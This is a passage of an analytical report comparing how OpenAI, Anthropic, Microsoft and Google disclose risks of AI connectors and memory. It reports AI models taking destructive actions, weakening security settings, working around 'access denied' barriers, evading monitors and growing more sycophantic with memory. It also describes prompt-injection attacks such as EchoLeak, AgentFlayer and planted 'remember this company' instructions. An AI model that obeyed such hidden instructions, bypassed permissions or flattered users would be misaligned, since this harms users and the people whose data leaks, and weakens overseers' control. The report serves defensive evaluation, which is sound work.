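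Even if every user reads a warning, it reaches only the people who use the product. A supplier whose confidential prices leak through a customer's email connector never saw the customer's settings screen and had no say in whether to accept the risk.

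## Do connector documents cover misuse, manipulation and autonomous action?

In their connector documents, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all warn business customers about prompt injection, and OpenAI and Anthropic also warn that an assistant may do damage by mistake. Staufer and colleagues' conclusion that enterprise platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security is therefore only partly true of these documents. But none of the four companies gives a figure for how often attacks succeed or mistakes happen, and none mentions that an assistant might unduly influence its user.

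The table below compares OpenAI's whitepaper, Anthropic's help and reference pages on connectors, Microsoft's security page for Microsoft 365 Copilot, and two Google sources. The Google sources are a blog post from its security team and an administrators' page about threats to Gemini, the assistant in Gmail and Google Docs. Gemini reads mail and files in Google's own apps, so a customer may never set up a connector, but a hostile email poses the same problem either way. The table's standard is lenient, since a vague sentence counts as naming a risk and an outside audit counts as a test.

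| Risk | Names the risk | Describes a safeguard | Reports a test | Gives a result in numbers | States residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | All four | All four | OpenAI, Microsoft | None | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft |
| Misuse | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI | None | None | None |
| Manipulation of the assistant by outsiders | All four | All four | Microsoft, Google | None | All four |
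| The assistant's influence on its user | None | None | None | None | None |
| Autonomous action | OpenAI, Anthropic | All four | None | None | OpenAI, Anthropic |

Connector documents cover data protection in the most detail, and some of the disclosures are candid. Anthropic explains that Claude asks for the permissions a connector lists as required or, if it lists none, for a default set that may be broader than the connector needs. Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP* also warns that when a company sets up a connector with one shared key, everyone who uses the connector gets that key's access. An administrator can act on both warnings, but no vendor reports how often its assistant has shown somebody the wrong file.

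### Manipulation by outsiders

OpenAI describes the most safeguards against prompt injection. It trains its models to put instructions from OpenAI and developers ahead of text in a document, and the training includes disguised attacks. Outside the model, it adds monitors, approval prompts and limits on the links ChatGPT can create. These added safeguards follow what OpenAI calls a source-and-sink model, in which an attack needs both a source (the hostile text) and a sink (the action that does the damage), so blocking either one stops it.

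Administrators can block some sources. In the whitepaper, OpenAI suggests a rule that lets ChatGPT search only messages from approved senders, so that a stranger's email never reaches the model. With this rule, ChatGPT also couldn't find a first inquiry from a new customer. Messages from an attacker who had broken into an approved supplier's account would still get through.

Connectors with their own buttons and forms can send ChatGPT short messages, which OpenAI calls whispers, that don't appear in the conversation. For example, a whisper might include the filter the user has just picked. OpenAI treats whispers as untrusted and says they can't carry out actions directly. A feature risk report would also describe what happened when testers put hostile instructions in a whisper.

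The whitepaper is weakest on results. OpenAI claims "measurably increased" resistance but gives no figure and doesn't name the test or the model. It had a figure at about that time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out within weeks of the whitepaper's June revision, and its flagship model, Sol, scored a perfect 1.000 on a prompt injection test for connectors, according to the AI security company NeuralTrust. OpenAI could have included that number in the whitepaper, with a sentence describing the test.

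Anthropic tells customers much less about how its defenses work. On its page about custom connectors, Anthropic advises people to be aware of prompt injection and says that Claude has built-in protections. In the longer setup guide, Anthropic explains that a malicious server may hide instructions in what it sends, and that the protections "attempt to block" them. It doesn't describe the protections on either page. Most of its advice is about choosing trustworthy servers and monitoring them.

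Anthropic's *Connector verification* defines three labels that help in choosing connectors. Anthropic has reviewed "Verified" connectors for quality and security, has run only automated checks on "Community" connectors, and hasn't reviewed "Custom" connectors. But whatever the label, an outside developer can change a connector's tools at any time, so a review may not cover what the connector can do today.

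The "Custom" label can also disappear. According to Anthropic, if a custom connector's address is on a domain that matches a listing in the company's directory, Claude shows that service's name and branding instead. This may be convenient, as Anthropic suggests, but employees could assume Anthropic had reviewed the connector.

Anthropic leaves it to users to watch for unexpected changes in a tool's behavior. For custom servers, OpenAI holds back new tools until an administrator has reviewed them. This approach is stronger because few employees would notice a change in a tool's behavior. Willison has made a similar complaint about Cowork, an Anthropic product for office work. VentureBeat reported that he doesn't think it is fair to tell ordinary users to look out for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". A salesperson who connects a calendar, for example, would not know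 what such actions look like.

Microsoft is more specific about its defenses. It runs classifiers, which are programs that try to recognize hostile instructions, at several points in Copilot. It requires a person to start or approve actions such as sending an email, and it removes routes by which data could leave unnecessarily. It also points out that an attacker who gets past these defenses can reach only the data the user can reach.

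Microsoft also hired an outside firm, Casaba Security, to test nine versions of Copilot across the Microsoft 365 products for ordinary software vulnerabilities and the risks on OWASP's list, including prompt injection. Microsoft says it promptly resolved what Casaba found and lets customers download the assessment from its trust center. That is better than anything in OpenAI's whitepaper or Anthropic's pages. But Microsoft doesn't disclose on the security page how many problems Casaba found, how serious they were or when the tests took place.

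Google's page for administrators concentrates on what staff will see. When someone asks Gemini to summarize their email, Gemini first checks the messages and leaves out any that seem to contain malicious instructions. The user then gets a notice such as "Some content was excluded for security reasons". This information is useful for a help desk, but a security team would also want to know how often Gemini leaves out legitimate messages. An employee who asks for a summary of supplier emails might miss a price increase because Gemini mistook the email for an attack, and the notice doesn't identify the excluded message.

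In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) explains how Google simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with a given defense switched on and then off, and compares the results. A feature risk report needs results like these because they come from testing the product as customers use it. Gavish, who works on Google's AI security team, reports that attacks now succeed less often but doesn't give the rate before or after. The only percentage in the post, 75 percent, is how much Google increased its production of artificial attack data.

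Gavish writes that prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". The four companies agree, more or less openly. An administrator who reads all their documents will learn that attacks sometimes work, but not whether one in ten succeeds or one in a million.

### Misuse by the user

Of the four vendors, only Microsoft names a specific kind of misuse in these documents. It inspects prompts and filters content to stop people from using Copilot for ransomware and other malware. OpenAI mentions protections against "abuse" in its whitepaper and says it moderates the calls ChatGPT makes to custom connectors, but it doesn't describe what a dishonest user might try. Anthropic and Google warn about hostile servers and emails on their pages, and assume the customer's own staff mean well.

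A malware filter wouldn't catch a dishonest employee looking for blackmail material. All four companies ban harmful uses in their terms, but a ban doesn't show whether the assistant would refuse. Searching a large archive for damaging material used to take days of reading, which deterred people. A connector removes that deterrent, so documents about connectors should cover this risk.

A company's practical safeguard is the log, which would show the searches afterward. OpenAI advises administrators to review it for "unexpected data access patterns". Administrators could follow that advice more easily if they had an example of such a pattern.

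### Mistakes and unrequested actions

In the whitepaper's passage on custom connectors, OpenAI warns about data loss from model errors. The same model operates OpenAI's own Outlook connector and could make the same errors there. For connectors in general, OpenAI describes approval prompts and limits on actions but doesn't explain what might go wrong if a company relaxed them.

Anthropic gives a broader warning, telling users to check that Claude's actions have no "destructive or unintended effects" and to choose "Allow always" only for tools they would trust to run unsupervised. Users can also block individual tools, for example to let Claude read a calendar but not delete events.

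But when Claude uses Research, a feature that searches hundreds of sources to investigate a question, it can call connector tools without asking for approval again. Anthropic advises people who use Research with custom connectors to turn off any tool that can write to another service, so the protection depends on users remembering to change a setting before they start a long task. Anthropic also tells these users to review Claude's approval requests carefully, but Claude may not make any during Research.

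Anthropic also sets a requirement for developers who list connectors in its directory. According to Anthropic's summary, connectors in finance, law, medicine and insurance must not allow irreversible or high-consequence actions without the user's explicit confirmation. An ordinary email connector falls outside those four fields, but it can also take irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a signed contract.

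Microsoft and Google present human approval mainly as a defense against attackers. Human approval also catches mistakes that no attacker caused, so the table lists both companies as having a safeguard for a risk they don't name. Microsoft warns on its security page that Copilot's answers may be inaccurate but doesn't discuss Copilot taking a wrong action. In August 2026, Google described four layers of defense for Studio, its tool for building agents in Workspace. One layer combines admin controls with user confirmation.

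### The assistant's influence on its user

None of the four companies discusses the assistant itself misleading users. OpenAI comes close when it warns of "misleading widget UIs", meaning buttons and forms that trick people into unsafe actions, but in that case an outside developer misleads the user.

Connectors make the issue more relevant at work than it might seem. An assistant that summarizes a manager's inbox in five lines determines which complaints the manager hears about, and its wording can make one employee sound difficult and another reasonable. This can happen without anyone intending it. A vendor could fairly reply that the problem lies in the model and that tests for it belong in the model's system card. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra does include a related test, which used long simulated conversations to see whether the model encouraged emotional reliance. OpenAI reports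 that it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test provides little evidence about how an assistant would summarize a manager's mail.

### What OpenAI reported about ChatGPT agent

The July 17, 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, which could use connectors, shows what the whitepapers and help pages leave out. OpenAI named three risks specific to the product: prompt injection, mistakes by the agent, and users asking it to do something harmful. It listed safeguards and gave results for each. The last column below shows Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent, running on the model o3.

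| What the agent did correctly | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored irrelevant or data-stealing instructions, text browser | 99.5% | Not given |
| Ignored such instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Avoided leaking data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Avoided fetching sensitive data and leaking it | 67% | 75% |
| Asked the user before relevant actions | 91.0% | 92.1% |
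| Asked before sending high-stakes messages | 99.9% | Not given |
| Asked before financial transactions | 100% | Not given |
| Refused privacy-invading tasks | 98.5% | Not given |
| Refused banned financial tasks, such as gambling | 97.0% | Not given |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers | 89.0% | 98% |

The new product did worse than Operator with o3 on four of the five measures where OpenAI gives both figures. A company seems very unlikely to put that in a security whitepaper. An administrator could learn from this table that the agent was very good at asking before it moved money, but much worse at resisting an attacker who wanted it to retrieve confidential information.

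OpenAI says in the card that it based the scenarios on attacks its testers had already found, and that it tested the model without the product's monitors and filters, so the 67 percent doesn't mean that a third of hostile web pages would have succeeded. It also says the 91 percent is too low, because the test wrongly marked many correct responses as failures.

Some of the good results rest on few tests. OpenAI manually tried eight risky tasks to see whether the agent would share private information by mistake, and the agent passed all eight. If those tasks were typical, that result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31 percent.

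Besides banning misuse, OpenAI trained the agent to refuse it, blocked certain websites and planned automated and human review of how people used the agent. OpenAI's privacy test is the closest match in these documents to the employee looking for blackmail material, though OpenAI doesn't specify whether the tasks involved a company's mail. The agent also passed ten manual tests that required it to refuse to make decisions about housing, jobs or credit from highly sensitive personal data.

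The card's prompt injection scores, however, all come from attacks placed on web pages, so the administrator can't tell from them how well the agent resists attacks that arrive in a connected mailbox. Yet OpenAI gave data from a connector as an example of what an attacker might steal. Outside security firms also tried to find ways of stealing data, but OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping attackers. It set no pass mark for prompt injection and reported no test of the agent's influence on its user.

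### Newer cards, and one perfect score

OpenAI later tested connectors directly, and GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score of 1.000. That score shouldn't reassure administrators, because OpenAI went on to drop the test as too easy, and Gray Swan's attackers had a 27 percent chance of beating the same model within 15 tries. Gray Swan's test also covered coding and computer use, so the two tests don't measure quite the same thing.

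OpenAI dropped a test called "Search and Function-Calling" at the same time and for the same reason. NeuralTrust reports that Sol scored 0.910 on function calling, or tool calling. If that figure comes from the dropped test, Sol failed about one case in 11. Astra may well have passed nearly all of the cases, but a published score would have shown whether it did.

The cards also show that the risk from autonomous action can rise from one model to the next. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking unrequested actions, although OpenAI says the rates remained low. NeuralTrust's summary of the card mentions deleted infrastructure and credentials moved without permission. An administrator who read only the whitepaper that summer would have known that write errors can destroy data, but not that OpenAI's newest model was more likely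 to overstep than the previous one.

Astra reversed the trend. In the simulated workplace tests, OpenAI found that without instructions about asking for approval, Sol took a destructive action in 2.9 percent of cases and weakened security settings in 8.1 percent, while Astra did neither. With the instructions, which users get by default, Sol's rates fell to zero and 1.9 percent.

In another test, OpenAI recorded whether the model respected a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, or looked for a way around it. This is closer to what happens when a connector reaches a locked folder. Sol looked for a way around in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them at the highest reasoning setting without the product's other safeguards. Even so, 19 percent matters to a company that uses permissions as its main defense, because an employee's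 account often has more than one route to the same file.

When OpenAI released Astra, it also began monitoring all customer tool use with the model for signs of misaligned behavior. This is probably the most important new safeguard against the risk of autonomous action in connectors, and OpenAI described it in the model's card. OpenAI also admits there that Astra can sometimes evade such monitors when testers instruct it to.

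OpenAI has now also tested misuse through connectors. It gave Astra harmful requests in conversations with plugins connected, judged both its actions and its words, and found that Astra recognized and avoided harm better than its predecessor. Counting the model's card therefore adds an entry to the misuse row, which is nearly empty in the table of connector documents.

Much the same is true of Anthropic, whose September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, influence operations that an agent runs by itself, and prompt injection. Anthropic calls the model its most robust yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark. The contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the November card for Mythos 5.2 also has sections on influence campaigns and prompt injection. These influence tests concern people misusing Claude to sway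 the public, not Claude swaying its own users.

Anthropic's safety reports and connector documents can differ greatly in what they tell a buyer about risk. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic disclosed in its card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier 2026 model, that persistent attackers got past its defenses more than half the time. Someone who reads the connector page learns that "Claude has built-in protections". These statements can both be true, and newer models are more robust, but a buyer would make different decisions depending on which statement they read.

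### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. An outsider could email an employee hidden instructions, and Copilot could later leak internal data without the employee clicking anything. Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and published its findings that June, after Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

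EchoLeak challenges the view that a connector mainly adds a path for data. Microsoft stresses that Copilot can access only what its user can access, and EchoLeak didn't break that rule. Copilot read files the employee was allowed to read, then leaked their contents. The approval requirement didn't help either, because the attack didn't need Copilot to send an email. Aim also reported bypassing the classifiers Microsoft relies on to detect such attacks.

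Microsoft doesn't say when Casaba did its work or which versions of the safeguards were in place, so we can't conclude that Casaba's testers missed the flaw. For the same reason, the security page can't show how much Microsoft had told customers about prompt injection before January 2025. It does show that the incident changed the document little. Microsoft promises there to add "new information about emerging risks", yet in December 2025, six months after Aim's publication, the page still didn't mention EchoLeak.

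A feature risk report would probably not have prevented the attack. Aim combined several weaknesses in a new way, and a report can only describe attacks that someone has thought to try. Microsoft also had good reason to keep quiet during the five months before the fix. But if Microsoft had published the classifiers' miss rate, administrators would have known that some hostile emails get through, and a cautious company might then have kept its most sensitive files out of Copilot's reach. A report would have been more valuable after the fix, when customers could have learned whether Microsoft had blocked only this attack or the whole family of similar attacks, and how the repaired product performed when retested.

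### AgentFlayer

In August 2025, researchers from the security firm Zenity presented AgentFlayer, a set of attacks on AI assistants. One of them worked on ChatGPT when it was connected to Google Drive. A document with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT search the user's files for secrets and send them to an attacker. Zenity had reported the attack to OpenAI earlier that year, and OpenAI had blocked it before the presentation.

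OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, published about three weeks before Zenity's talk, listed theft of data from a connector as a possible result of prompt injection. OpenAI therefore warned the public about this kind of attack in a safety report before Zenity presented it, though the warning may have come partly from Zenity, which had already contacted OpenAI. The warning also applied to agent mode, while Zenity's attack worked in ordinary conversations. People who had never used agent mode would have had little reason to read the card.

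The whitepaper refers to AgentFlayer by name, so it must have been written after the attack and can't count as a warning. In its only sentence on the attack, OpenAI writes that monitors and other tools "can" mitigate prompts like those used in it. OpenAI doesn't explain what the attack did, which connector it used, what OpenAI changed or whether anyone has repeated the attack since. An administrator who doesn't recognize the name has to look it up elsewhere.

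A report on the connector might have helped before this attack. ChatGPT had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, and a tester who checked for them would have had an obvious experiment to run. OpenAI's link controls and Lockdown Mode's limits on images both restrict how data gets out, which the permission checks on Google Drive would not have affected.

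## Is memory only a data protection matter?

Vendors mostly document memory as a store of personal data that customers need to view, delete and export. But memory also affects an assistant's answers, so it can do harm without leaking anything. For example, if an assistant has stored the claim that one supplier is the most reliable, a purchasing manager who relies on its advice might overpay that supplier for years.

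### How a stored detail gets into an answer

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next by itself, so the product around it has to save text and show it to the model again. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues explain in *PersistBench* (2026) that assistants usually add the saved items to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. In the simplest design, the model reads every saved item, relevant or not, before the user's question. "The user is vegetarian" then affects a request for dinner ideas much as if the user had just typed it.

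OpenAI has changed how ChatGPT decides what to save. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 launch post, ChatGPT at first wrote short notes during a conversation, usually after a cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which goes through past chats and works out what to keep. The June 2026 version relies on dreaming much more heavily and revises memories as time passes. After the trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

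OpenAI illustrates the effect of outdated memory with a user who wants takeout from somewhere still open. ChatGPT suggests all-night restaurants in Singapore, where it is 5:19 a.m., when its memory is stale, and places near the user's home in California when its memory is updated. The question is the same both times, so the user can't tell from it why the answers differ.

OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists possible sources of memory beyond what users say, including uploaded files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. A supplier's email could therefore affect an answer in a conversation that has nothing to do with email. ChatGPT may also use remembered details to word a web search.

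### What the memory pages tell customers

The table below compares OpenAI's page with Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Microsoft's page for Copilot administrators, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, along with related pages from the same companies.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
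| What users can view | A summary that may omit details, and in some versions a list of saved memories | Everything remembered, by topic | A list of saved memories | A list of saved information |
| What happens to memories when a user deletes a chat | Separately saved memories stay | Memories stay | Saved memories stay; inferred details go within seven days if no other chat contains them | Not stated for saved information |
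| What administrators control | Memory settings and permissions by role | On or off for the organization; switching off deletes everyone's memories | On or off for some or all users | Whether users may delete conversations or start temporary ones |
| Records for compliance | Enterprise export includes memories | Exports include memories; no log of members' edits | Search and export; no audit log of memory actions | Vault can keep conversations that users delete |

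OpenAI discloses that a user who wants to remove a detail completely may have to delete the saved memory, the chat where it came up and any file that contains it, and disconnect the app it came from. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the detail up. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. By default it doesn't train models on business customers' content, but it may train on remembered information from personal accounts unless the user opts out.

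HIPAA, the US health privacy law, generally requires a vendor to sign a contract called a business associate agreement before handling patient records. OpenAI says its agreement doesn't cover improved memory, its name for the new system. The feature is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated Enterprise workspaces. Administrators can switch it on, but OpenAI then tells the customer's staff not to enter patient information. Anthropic is stricter and doesn't offer memory to organizations with business associate agreements.

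Anthropic also keeps memory off by default in its Team and Enterprise plans. Claude doesn't store sensitive topics such as health or religion unless the user opts in, and it never stores some details, including financial account numbers. But deleting a conversation no longer deletes what Claude learned from it, as it did in the older version of memory. The user now has to delete that separately, so an employee who learned the old rule could easily leave information in memory.

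Microsoft leaves Copilot's memory on by default and stores it in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. The mailbox's encryption and legal search tools cover this folder, but retention policies don't, so a company that deletes Copilot chats after three months will still have the memories Copilot formed from them. Administrators also can't restrict what kinds of information Copilot remembers. They may need to check these points again, because Microsoft (2025), in a notice last updated in September, scheduled memory based on chat history for general release from the middle of that month.

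Google's business pages focus on keeping conversations. Google (2026) extended Vault, its tool for legal retention, to the Gemini app. If a user deletes a conversation that is under a legal hold, the user can no longer see it but their company still has it. User deletion and temporary chats are off by default for companies that use Vault for Gemini, according to Google's *Control temporary chats and chat deletion in the Gemini App*. Google's most ambitious form of memory, which draws on Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history, was available only to personal accounts in March 2026, according to Google.

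ChatGPT Enterprise customers have been able to export memories since 2024, when OpenAI announced the feature in *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*. That was almost two years before OpenAI launched the current memory system, so a company with legal duties should check whether the export includes what ChatGPT now infers in the background.

These pages answer most of the questions a privacy officer would ask, but none of them reports how often memory makes an answer worse.

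### Planted memories

In 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary companies were trying to plant favorable statements about themselves in people's assistants. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, plus an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies, none of them criminals or hackers, worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law, and one sold security products. Free tools, marketed as a way to get recommended by AI, make it easy to add buttons with such prompts.

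Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the instruction. It says the results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several reported behaviors. The research is good evidence that respectable businesses will try this, but not of how often it works.

Data protection measures do little against planted memories. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks a button that plants an instruction in an assistant's memory. Weeks later, having forgotten the click, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare cloud providers and signs a contract worth millions. The assistant never reads a forbidden file or sends anything out, so a rule about email recipients wouldn't help. Lockdown Mode wouldn't help either, because it leaves memory on. Training a model to distrust instructions in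 documents may not help much, because this instruction arrives as though the user had typed it.

Microsoft gives security teams ready-made searches that find such links in email and Teams messages and identify who clicked them. But Copilot doesn't log memory actions for administrators, so a team would have to search those employees' memories to learn whether Copilot stored anything. Microsoft published the warning as security research. Its memory page for administrators, which explains the missing log, doesn't mention planted memories.

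### Does memory make an assistant more agreeable?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. Memory could plausibly make it worse, since stored information about a user's beliefs can help a model predict what that user would like to hear. Three studies have tested this, with very different results.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real people's conversations. For two weeks, 38 US college students asked a study chatbot their everyday questions, and the researchers condensed each student's chats into a memory profile. They then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong. The changes below are in percentage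 points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the student's full chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations behind it. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize that came with the profile may matter more than the facts in it. If so, vendors could reduce the problem by rewording an instruction that customers never see. The GPT 5.1 result shows that the effect isn't inevitable. A model graded the answers and agreed with human graders about 82 percent of the time, which is good enough to trust the large differences but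 not the small ones.

The students also rated explanations of political issues by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini. Their chat history alone did not significantly change how closely the explanations matched their views. The match improved only when the model could infer those views from the history.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more tightly controlled test in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. The researchers, most of them at Meta, gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented users and counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or doubt. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. All 14 models got worse, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

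In their control conditions, a profile of a different user made little difference, and a long conversation about science, mathematics and code reduced inappropriate agreement by about 1.5 points. So neither length alone nor the mere presence of a profile can explain the increase. Long conversations containing personal details raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when they came from someone else. The researchers advise developers not to treat profiles as neutral background, and to consider leaving them out when a task calls for factual correction.

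Pulipaka and colleagues report by far the highest figure, with the typical model failing 97 percent of the sycophancy cases in their benchmark. The researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and they counted a case as failed if any of three attempts went wrong, so the result doesn't mean that memory ruins nearly every conversation. The benchmark is better suited to comparing models. GPT-5.2, the best of the 18, failed 59 percent of cases, while three models failed all of them. Models also failed substantially less often when the researchers removed the memories, so difficult questions can't explain all the failures.

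Together, the studies make it likely that memory increases sycophancy in many models, though how much depends heavily on the model and on how the product presents the memories. But all three teams built their own version of memory, and none tested GPT-6 Astra or any other model an administrator would likely choose in late 2026. Only the vendor can easily repeat these tests on the current model with its real memory system and hidden instructions.

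### Errors that carry over

OpenAI built the new system partly because old memories go out of date, and it tested ChatGPT on questions whose right answers change over time. ChatGPT answered 75.1 percent of them correctly, according to Digital Applied's *ChatGPT 'Dreaming V3' Memory* (2026), which cites charts in the launch post. It scored 82.8 percent on recalling facts about the user, up from 41.5 percent in 2024, and 71.3 percent on following preferences. These are large improvements, but ChatGPT still got about a quarter of the time-sensitive questions wrong.

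Automatic revision can also introduce mistakes. If an employee mentions that a supplier might lose its contract in June, ChatGPT could later remember that the supplier did lose it. Unlike an ordinary wrong answer, which affects one conversation, this mistake could affect the answer to every later question about suppliers. OpenAI doesn't report how often background updates turn a correct memory into a wrong one.

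A model can also apply a correct memory where it isn't relevant. Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether models let facts from one part of a user's life distort answers about another. The typical model failed on 53 percent of these cases, which the researchers had again chosen to be hard. The worst combination was memories about education affecting questions about health. When the researchers swapped in memories from unrelated cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12.

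Filtering memories more strictly reduces these failures but can make memory nearly useless. The researchers showed the models only memories whose wording was close enough to the question's. At the strictest setting, failures from misplaced memories fell from 50 percent to zero, and sycophancy failures fell from 88 to 14 percent. But the models then failed to make full use of helpful memories 97 percent of the time, up from 20 percent. Having another model choose the memories kept memory more useful but barely affected sycophancy.

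OpenAI and Anthropic both let users confine memory to a single project, which should keep details of one client's work out of another's. Neither company states on its memory page how well this works.

### What developers have tested, and where they say so

OpenAI's launch post describes tests of recall, preferences and staying up to date, all of which measure whether memory works as intended. It doesn't mention testing whether ChatGPT stores planted instructions or agrees with people more when it has stored more about them. The help page doesn't describe such a test either, and the table of contents of OpenAI's connector whitepaper lists no section on memory.

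Anthropic's memory page has one sentence on the subject: "We apply safeguards and conduct evaluations to memory to help keep users safe". It doesn't name the evaluations or give any results, so a customer can't tell whether they covered sycophancy, planted memories or only the storage of sensitive information.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of sycophancy and published a post-mortem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite the post-mortem when they warn that sycophancy can erode trust and reinforce false beliefs. It, too, is separate from the documents an administrator reads when deciding whether to allow memory.

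The most relevant results are in OpenAI's system cards, from the persistence test of dots and the emotional reliance test of GPT-6 Astra. Neither test covered memory in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so an administrator who read the help page, the launch post and the system cards would still have no figure for that feature.

### Can users fix this by inspecting and deleting memories?

Microsoft advises people to check what their assistant remembers and delete anything they don't recognize. This works best when a planted memory appears in a list. It suits the current version of Claude's memory well, since Anthropic says users can see exactly what Claude remembers and can edit or delete each topic. But users have to keep checking, because Claude keeps saving new memories during conversations. A company can't easily do this for its staff, because owners can't view or edit individual memories,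 although they can export them.

Memories are harder to inspect reliably when the assistant infers them in the background. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary may leave out details, and that the "Sources" shown below an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Google says its label for answers that used saved information is sometimes wrong. Users of these products can correct the errors they find, but the assistant's memory may still contain errors that the summary doesn't show.

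Deletion can also be temporary. In Copilot, a user removes inferences from past chats by switching off the chat history setting. If the user switches it back on within 30 days, Copilot restores the deleted inferences, according to Microsoft. An employee who had switched it off to clear a mistake would then get the mistake back. Copilot also merges related saved memories and updates old ones, as Microsoft explains, so a planted sentence might be unrecognizable by the time someone reviews the list.

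Even a complete and permanent list wouldn't prevent sycophancy. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, profiles that fitted the user increased sycophancy, while profiles of someone else made little difference. A user who checked their own fitting profile would find it accurate and have no reason to delete anything. Their only remedy is to turn memory off, at least for questions where an honest second opinion matters.

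Customers could learn more by comparing answers with and without memory. ChatGPT lets people choose whether a temporary chat uses their memories, so an employee can ask the same question both ways. The comparison is imperfect because the "Unpersonalized" option also drops custom instructions and plugins, but it could still expose a planted preference for one supplier in a few minutes. Detecting an average change of 7 percentage points in how often the assistant agrees would take several hundred questions, which is reasonable for a vendor but too much work for most customers.

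## Who can check the evidence, and how reliable is it?

Most customers can't ask an assistant several hundred questions, so they have to rely on tests that somebody else ran. The usual argument for trusting an accountant over a developer is that an accountant who signs a SOC 2 opinion must be independent of the vendor. The accountant also needs a license, which people who write system cards don't, and risks a complaint to a state licensing board for ignoring professional standards.

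That argument assumes the accountant did the work properly. In 2026, accountants themselves warned that some of their colleagues might not be doing so.

### "Fast and easy" SOC 2 reports

Sean Linton, an audit partner, chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* in February, he warned that examiners were seeing signs that speed and ease may come "at the expense of quality and objectivity". He was referring to the dozens of software companies that now help vendors prepare for an examination. Their tools can save work, for instance by pulling evidence directly from a client's systems so that nobody has to submit screenshots. But some of these companies promise "compliance", a word accountants never use in SOC 2 examinations, within weeks or even hours.

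Most of the software companies aren't accounting firms, so they can't sign the opinion. Some have built networks of firms, often small, that can. Their marketing sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said you could compare any five reports from such an operation and find that only the client's logo differed. Schellman issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

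O'Brien and Linton work for firms that compete with the fast providers, so they have a commercial reason to complain. The software companies reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. But the AICPA has since acted on their complaint, which suggests it is about more than competition.

The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, published in April, explains how a software company can gain influence over an accountant. The company may sell a package that includes the examination and set the accountant's fee. It may also fix the deadline, sit in on discussions with the client, or charge the accountant for access to evidence. An accountant who gets most clients from one software company has an obvious reason to please it. Under the profession's ethics code, accountants must set their own fees and turn down work if they can't reduce a serious threat to their independence. Advertising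 a "100% pass rate" may also break the code. A buyer who reads the finished opinion would normally see none of these arrangements.

### What peer reviewers now look for

Accounting firms have other accountants check samples of their work, a process called peer review. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes an alert about SOC 2 that the AICPA sent these reviewers in May 2026. According to the alert, reviewing one SOC 2 file is often not enough, because a copied file can look adequate and the reviewer may notice the copying only after opening another. Reviewers should also find out which outside platforms the firm uses, whether its timelines are reasonable and whether it adapts its work to each client.

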